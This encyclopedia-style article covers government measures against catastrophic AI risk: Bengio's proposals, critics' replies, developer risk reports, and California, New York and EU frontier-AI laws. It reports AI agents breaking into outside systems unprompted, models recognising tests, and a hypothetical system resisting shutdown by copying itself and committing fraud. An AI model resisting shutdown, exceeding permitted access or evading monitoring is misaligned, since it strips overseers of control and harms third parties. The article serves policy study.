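# Government interventions against catastrophic AI risk: regulation, international agreements and classified research funding

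## The risks at issue and the four points where governments can act

Governments try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through laws, international agreements and publicly funded research programmes. Catastrophic harm means mass death, vast economic damage or a lasting loss of human control, though each law sets its own threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wrote an early outline of such measures. He presented it to a US Senate subcommittee as *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that July, and revised it for the *Harvard Data Science Review* as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024).

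### Frontier models, compute, weights and misalignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a narrow program such as a chess engine, a general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about virology. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so those of 2023 no longer qualify.

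*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes how developers build such models. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called model weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and then have no practical way to take them back.

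Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The first stage, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawmakers like compute as a yardstick because few organisations can afford that much of it, and because a regulator can ask for the figure before anyone knows what the finished model can do. However, it has become less exact. According to Bengio and colleagues, more of the recent gains have come from refinement after the first training stage and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. A count of training operations does not include the computing a model does while answering.

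Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, compares it to a problem with contracts. A company that hires a contractor cannot write down every circumstance it cares about, so the contractor can follow the letter of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. A developer who gives an AI system a goal has the same problem, and a more competent system may be better at finding the loophole. Competence and goals are also separable, as Bengio told the senators. Someone who replaces a harmless instruction with a malicious one can apply the same skill to the new goal.

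### Three routes to catastrophe

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, distinguishes three risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to the AI systems themselves. Researchers disagree about how likely these risks are, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is among the doubters.

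The chaos would come from misuse, meaning harm that people deliberately cause with AI. In the testimony's most extreme example, someone without the training to make a pathogen gives the job to an AI system, which orders DNA from biotechnology companies over the internet and hires people, who may not know what they are helping to make, to assemble the pieces. Bengio concedes that such things were possible before AI, but he worries about how many more people could now attempt them. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to build biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues record.

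Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. It can begin when an operator gives a very capable system an ordinary task, an internet connection and a bank account. The system cannot finish the task if someone turns it off, so staying on becomes part of the plan. It copies itself to other computers, raises money through fraud or trading, and pays people to do the jobs it cannot do. For most of these steps, Bengio asks whether a system with superhuman abilities would find them impossible. His argument concerns the burden of proof and gives no probability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*, a small real episode occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted a human.

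AI could also lead to an extreme concentration of power, even without terrorists or malfunctioning systems. A government could win an election and then use superior AI against its opponents, tracking them through cameras and online conversations and suppressing them with AI-driven policing and weapons. Bengio has the same worry about companies, since only a few build frontier models and the people in charge of a superhuman system would have more power than anyone in history. Efforts to reduce the other two risks can make this one worse. For example, restricting access to the most dangerous systems helps prevent misuse, but it leaves more power with those who still have access.

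### The four factors

People contribute to the harm in all of these scenarios, through malice, negligence or a poor grasp of the consequences. Bengio rests his case for government action on that, because rules can change what people do. He groups the conditions for major harm under four headings, which he calls choke points:

- Access: who can use or modify powerful AI systems, under what duties and oversight. His comparison is with passenger jets, which very few people may fly, and only after others have checked their skill and trustworthiness.
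- Misalignment: whether the system will act as its operators intend and within society's norms, and how anyone could test that.
- Raw intellectual power: how well the system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, its computing resources and its data.
- Scope of actions: what the system can affect, directly or through people, and how well society can limit the damage. A system that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls a building's heating.

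A government that has little control over one of these four points can still act on another. The testimony describes all four as necessary for major harm, which is a little too strong, since a terrorist could do major harm with a perfectly obedient model that isn't misaligned in the ordinary sense.

Capability has advanced the most since 2023, when Bengio thought that AI still lacked some of what it needed to reason. By 2025, models that reason in explicit steps were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two later models exceeded that trend.

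### One attack, four places to stop it

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an AI-assisted attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is around ten thousand times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. Smaller AI-assisted intrusions do happen. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that by November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations.

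The group first needs a model that is good at hacking. Licensing restricts access to such models by requiring developers or users to get official approval. Bengio would license the companies and people who work with highly capable systems, and keep the weights and source code of models above a critical level of competence from everyone else. But a licence works only on models that the licensing state can reach. The Center for AI Safety reports that Taiwanese researchers found Chinese state-sponsored hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is weaker than the best but cheap to run and less likely to refuse a malicious request. With AI's help, these hackers now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Limits on the best models would do little to stop attackers like these.

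If the group does get hold of a strong model, the next obstacle is that the model may refuse to help attack a utility. Its developer presumably meant it to refuse, but someone has to check that it does. The policy for this is an independent audit, backed by a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. Bengio adds semi-automated screening of users' requests for signs of dangerous intent. The audit would matter even without attackers. For example, a utility might tell an AI agent to probe its defences, and the agent might pursue the task so literally that it trips live equipment.

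To judge how capable a model would have to be, GovAI looked at two ways to cause the blackout, through physical damage to critical equipment or through a cascading failure that the attackers trigger and then sustain. Neither depends on a single rare technical skill. The hard part seems to be coordinating many different abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. This makes regulation harder, because it is easier to write a rule around one dangerous skill. It also led GovAI to conclude that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, since a model that enabled low-skilled people to carry it out would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. A $10 billion attack looks much easier to carry out and may make a better threshold. The effect of AI on the states with the strongest hackers is unclear, since some may already be able to mount the larger attack but hold back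 for fear of retaliation.

Bengio's policies on capability are to register models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and to monitor and possibly restrict the compute, algorithms and data that go into them. Tests can then show what a registered model can do. AISI uses two simulations for this kind of testing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes them as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Two years before AISI's 2026 tests, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to an AISI statement quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In the 2026 tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to finish both simulations, completing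 the industrial one in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that the simulated networks are small and undefended and that the model starts with a foothold inside, so the result is weak evidence about a utility that is watching for intruders. Performance kept rising and did not plateau as testers let the models compute for longer, so an attacker with money can buy some extra capability that registration based on training compute would miss.

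The scope of attackers' actions depends on what they can reach once they have a working tool. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring software, against a common line of industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in power and water plants. The attackers scan the internet for controllers that run outdated software or have weak protection. The remedies are old: taking the controllers off the internet, installing security patches, setting passwords and watching for unusual network traffic.

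Governments can recommend such measures or require them, but requiring them has proved hard. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to impose basic cybersecurity on water utilities under President Biden, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Experts told Sabin that AI has mainly cut the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses, rather than changed how they get into these systems. For a power grid, the fourth factor is therefore probably the most dependable, because a controller with no internet connection is harder to reach with any model, licensed or not. The damage so far has been limited. Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days in the summer of 2026, but this did not affect the country's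 wider power supply.

### What Bengio asked governments to do

Bengio based a three-part programme on the four factors, starting with regulation. He wanted mandatory standards instead of voluntary guidelines, independent audits of potential harm, and criminal law to restrict or prohibit AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The scrutiny would go beyond what governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power. Because the technology changes quickly, he proposed that the law state broad objectives and leave the details to regulations that officials can revise. National regulators would enforce global minimum standards, trade barriers would put pressure on countries that stay out, and a treaty with a supporting UN agency would keep national rules consistent.

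The second part is a large increase in research on AI safety and governance, with results open to everyone. It bears most directly on misalignment. Bengio said this problem had not been solved, and that nobody could show that any advanced system of the time was safe against loss of control. He compared the effort he had in mind to the space programme and nuclear technology.

The third part is research on countermeasures, meaning defences against dangerous AI systems and against people armed with them. A network of secure laboratories in several countries would carry it out, sharing some of the work and classifying the rest. Bengio calls this a "Plan B". Some countries will have weak rules or none, some companies and armies will cut corners under competition, criminals will ignore the law, and regulation may arrive too late. If a dangerous system appears anyway, society needs some means of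 limiting what it can do. The defences he has in mind include AI systems more capable than people. These would be dangerous too if their makers could not align them, so the third part depends on progress in the second.

These interventions would give a great deal of power to a licensed company, a regulator or a state laboratory. Bengio had already asked in his testimony how to limit access without concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". Part of his answer was to require a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-good objectives. The 2024 essay calls for strong democratic governance of powerful AI systems "whether they are in private hands or under government authority".

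## The case for and against exceptional government action

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They suggest that the more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. Bengio's licensing proposal has the first two. It would restrict companies because of harm he anticipates, and it would burden developers as well as the criminals who misuse their models. But he wanted it enacted through legislatures and treaties rather than emergency decrees.

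### The argument for intervention

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton made the case for strong measures in *Science*, with 23 co-authors. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Their argument depends on four premises:

- Developers do not bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.
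- Competition punishes the cautious.
- Some harms cannot be undone.
- Waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio compares AI companies to fossil fuel producers and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Both groups profited from ignoring the harm to others. The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes the same point in the *Washington University Law Review* (2024) and calls the case for regulatory intervention "strong".

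A developer's mistakes have already affected outsiders on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models got into real systems whose owners had no part in the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

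The premise is weaker for harms of moderate size. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI governance, grants some merit to the argument that market forces will reward safety. A coding agent that deletes customers' files will lose customers, so its developer has a strong reason to fix it. Catastrophes are different because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times larger would cost its shareholders no more.

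The evidence that cautious organisations lose out to competitors is more mixed. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that every frontier company underinvests in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. The *Science* paper predicts similar pressure on the organisations that use AI, because a company or an army that pays people to check an AI system's decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

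Anthropic's record supports both sides. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a public exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin criticized, among other things, the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. This version dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, but it is roughly what one would expect if competition makes companies less cautious. However, Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model, filtering aggressively for biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible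 development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, after the incidents of 2026. So companies can be cautious despite competition, but caution puts them at a disadvantage, and a government that relies on it depends on each company's willingness to keep accepting that disadvantage. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a lasting reduction in the risk of losing control will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the whole industry and in every country that matters.

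Irreversible harm is a problem because so many safety rules come from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules for the next aircraft. That method fails if nobody can recover from the first accident. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors fear such an accident from a system that copies itself, as in Bengio's loss-of-control scenario, and exploits security holes it had planted in other software. Nothing like this has happened, so the claim that AI could cause an irreversible accident depends on reasoning about future systems. Releasing an open-weight model is already irreversible, though in a milder way.

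Bengio thinks the possible loss is so large that even people who expect great benefits from AI should favor slowing it down. If AI might double human life expectancy but might also kill everyone or end democracy, he would rather slow down and find the cure for cancer a bit later. This seems right if the risk is substantial, but it's less clear if the risk is tiny, because people would also die during the delay, and people routinely accept small risks of death for much less than a cure for cancer.

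One argument against waiting for proof is that laws, regulators and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to set up, and nobody knows when AI will match human experts. Bengio says that before ChatGPT came out, most AI researchers, himself included, thought its abilities were decades away.

Proof may also arrive late, even when a company has all the records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised access by its models and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, and found it only in August, about seven months later, after noticing that it had overlooked a set of transcripts.

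The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, adds that testing before release is becoming harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the report, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. Bengio concludes that policymakers must now act, but the report itself makes no policy recommendations.

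Externalities and competition are ordinary reasons to regulate. Governments regulate car makers and chemical plants on the same grounds, and someone who accepts both reasons may still want only standards and inspections. The case for acting before there is clear evidence of harm depends on the claims that the harm could be irreversible and that waiting is dangerous, and the main critics dispute this part of the argument.

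### AI as a normal technology

The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, both of which changed the world, but slowly. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Organisations have even more reason to go slowly in risky settings. For example, a widely used sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

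They don't rely on slow adoption when they discuss misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They focus instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. They also support some regulation, in the form of rules for highly consequential uses as these appear. A legal review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

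Narayanan and Kapoor respond to concerns about misalignment by arguing that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything critical. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it.

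The incidents of 2026 pose a difficulty for this reply, because Claude got into other people's systems through a configuration error during a test, and nobody had decided to trust it with that access. But a badly configured test is an ordinary engineering failure with a routine fix. The models' growing ability to recognise tests seems a more serious problem, since developers' evaluations and customers' trial periods both assume that a system will behave later as it does under observation.

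#### What restrictions would cost

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their strongest criticism at nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are public and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

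If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities from the public has to keep adding restrictions. It would have to limit open-weight models, then paid access to the strongest closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. The two ask supporters of intervention where they would stop. The restrictions would mostly burden legitimate users, and they might be permanent, since AI won't be the last digital technology that criminals can use.

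Critics of exceptional government action cite encryption as a case where a government restricted a technology that turned out to be mainly protective. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in backdoors for its own use, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But thalidomide is an equally good example of a government acting too late, and we can't tell from either case which one AI will resemble.

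The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is also debatable, because frontier training still depends on large numbers of specialised chips. Narayanan and Kapoor call US export controls on chips a modest measure and do not object to them in principle, but they doubt that such controls can keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long.

#### Why they distrust the probabilities

A common way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a restriction causes society a loss C but lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. By this method, the restriction is worthwhile if d × L is greater than C.

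Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can fill in these numbers for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there is no such record or model for AI catastrophe. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. If two advisers' values of d differ by a factor of 1,000, so does the most they would pay for the same policy. L is no easier to estimate, because some people count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that almost any restriction passes the test.

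Another argument, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, requiring a licence to develop a model needs much more justification than spending public money on defences, even if the two have the same calculated value.

Bengio could accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about probabilities, because he doesn't ask for a precise figure. When the possible loss includes human extinction, he wants very strong evidence that the risk is negligible before anyone goes ahead. He therefore treats weak estimates as a reason for caution, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such estimates give the state a good enough reason to interfere.

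#### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In cybersecurity this includes paying people who report software flaws, installing patches faster, and using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. In biosecurity it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work wherever the attack comes from, and they don't depend on keeping a secret. A policy that relies on restricting access can fail all at once if someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheap way to train an equivalent.

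Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the internet. When worms began spreading through networks, governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders use them heavily. They concede that the transition was painful and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

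Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the US federal government is bad at providing them. Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can do it alone. The failed attempt to impose basic cybersecurity on American water utilities is consistent with their view. It also suggests that resilience can still require the government to impose rules, though on utilities instead of AI developers.

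Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against misuse, which society has long experience of defending against, and weaker against loss of control to a system that nobody can stop. The *Science* paper also calls for resilience, but it predicts that sufficiently capable AI will get around defences that people have built, which is a reason for the aligned defensive AI that Bengio's "Plan B" requires. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals, such as encouraging open-weight models and competition, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They acknowledge this and recommend pursuing these policies cautiously while being ready to change course.

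### Innovation, regulatory capture and China

Critics who care most about innovation point out that rules delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, argues that professional and nongovernmental bodies have already developed important ethical norms for algorithms and draw attention to the risks algorithms pose. Such norms are quick to write and easy to revise, but also easy to drop, as Anthropic's withdrawn commitment shows. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would limit the harm to innovation by concentrating scrutiny on the few most powerful systems and sparing small models and low-risk academic research.

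Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its rules to make them serve its own interests. Licensing makes this more likely, because a large company can afford the paperwork and a start-up may not be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a concentrated market harms safety in two ways. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw affects them all, and only the few companies that build such models can give researchers the deep access that safety work needs.

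In 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better, and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law, SB 53, than the one that passed. The episode is a reason to be suspicious when a developer writes its own rules. It is a weaker argument against regulation in general, since part of the complaint was that the bill would have removed protections the states had already enacted.

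People who believe AI is extremely dangerous may still not want to restrict it, because of competition with China. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must keep control of its direction and cannot slow its own defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

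This objection has real force against a long national pause or a slow licensing process. It has very little against incident reports or better protection of model weights, which would also make it harder for a rival state to steal them. Bengio thinks rival countries have a rational interest in binding each other to common rules, as they did over nuclear weapons, but whether they would comply is a separate problem.

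### Risk estimates and the evidence of 2026

Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI and expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It also quotes Hinton, who once called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and said in April 2024 that he actually put the existential threat above 50%. One person's figures can thus differ by a factor of five, depending on the question and when it is asked. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number.

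Researchers can think well of present models and still worry about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) wrote for colleagues at Anthropic that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about later ones. Quoting only half of this position can make the experts seem more divided than they are.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the fullest public case about present risk, argued that catastrophic risk from misalignment in the company's models was low. Its eight main claims include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as relevant abilities changing suddenly as models grow,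 or models recognising tests more often than it believes.

METR's reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was low, but not with much of its reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought in October that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

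If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that safety disappears as models improve, and it is hard to measure how much remains. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, the model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR relied partly on earlier trends to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

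In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. Outsiders can only partly check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

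Forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve, both before ChatGPT and in AISI's recent estimate for hacking tasks. This supports Bengio's case for preparing early, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the economy would change slowly, which has held up better. When they wrote in May 2026, US growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. Capabilities can advance quickly while most of the economy changes slowly, and advanced capabilities could be enough for a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control, even without wider economic change.

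### Disagreements about facts and about the burden of proof

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure how far openly available models are behind the frontier. If the gap is only a few months, restricting the best models gains a few months, and the benefit depends on whether hospitals and utilities can use that time. Researchers can also study whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether alignment tests still work on models that recognise them. It is harder to find out whether AI systems that improve their own successors will cause a sudden jump in ability. Cotra thinks this uncertainty makes it difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

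Other disputes would remain even if everyone had the same data. Two people could agree that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10% and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, because that depends on their views of political authority and their attitudes to risk. Bengio would make developers show that their systems are safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor would make the state justify its restrictions to people who don't share the fears behind them.

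Both sides can accept some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, because these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. The Institute for Law & AI argues for keeping options open, on the assumption that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what form it will take. Cotra would start with far more published evidence, because companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

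Licensing and limits on open-weight models are harder to agree on. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A sceptic who expects those milestones to be far away would give up little by agreeing to such a rule now. But such a rule only works if someone can tell when a model has reached the milestone, and METR's hardest tasks were not enough to establish the limits of Mythos 5.

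## Laws that require safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

Legislatures have begun with the measures that Bengio and his critics both accept. The lightest binding form of regulation leaves technical decisions to the developer, which writes and publishes its own safety framework. The law requires the developer to follow that framework, report serious incidents to the state, and let its staff report dangers freely. No official has to approve a model before its release.

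*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that regulating too early may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and uses it to write better laws later. One of the study's writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the reports, which puts them close to their subject. But their reasoning implies that such a law can fairly be judged by whether officials hear about the important incidents.

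### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments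 of catastrophic risk from models that its own staff use.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current safety framework but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule permits changes such as Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

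Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in SB 53. A frontier model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

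- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

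Only the last of these can apply before anyone or anything has come to harm.

New York's governor signed the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds and four kinds of incident as SB 53, but it is stricter in several places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. They have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write further rules, and large developers will fund it. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, they must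 also register with the office by filing a statement of ownership and contacts, but the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe.

Both laws require smaller frontier developers, as well as large ones, to report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

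### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires more of developers than the American laws do. It sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

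The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing and following the code gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must convince the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories have to analyse four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where these help to reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore receives more information than California's regulators do, though the public may receive less than under California's law.

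| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before the first date have until 2 August 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
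| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
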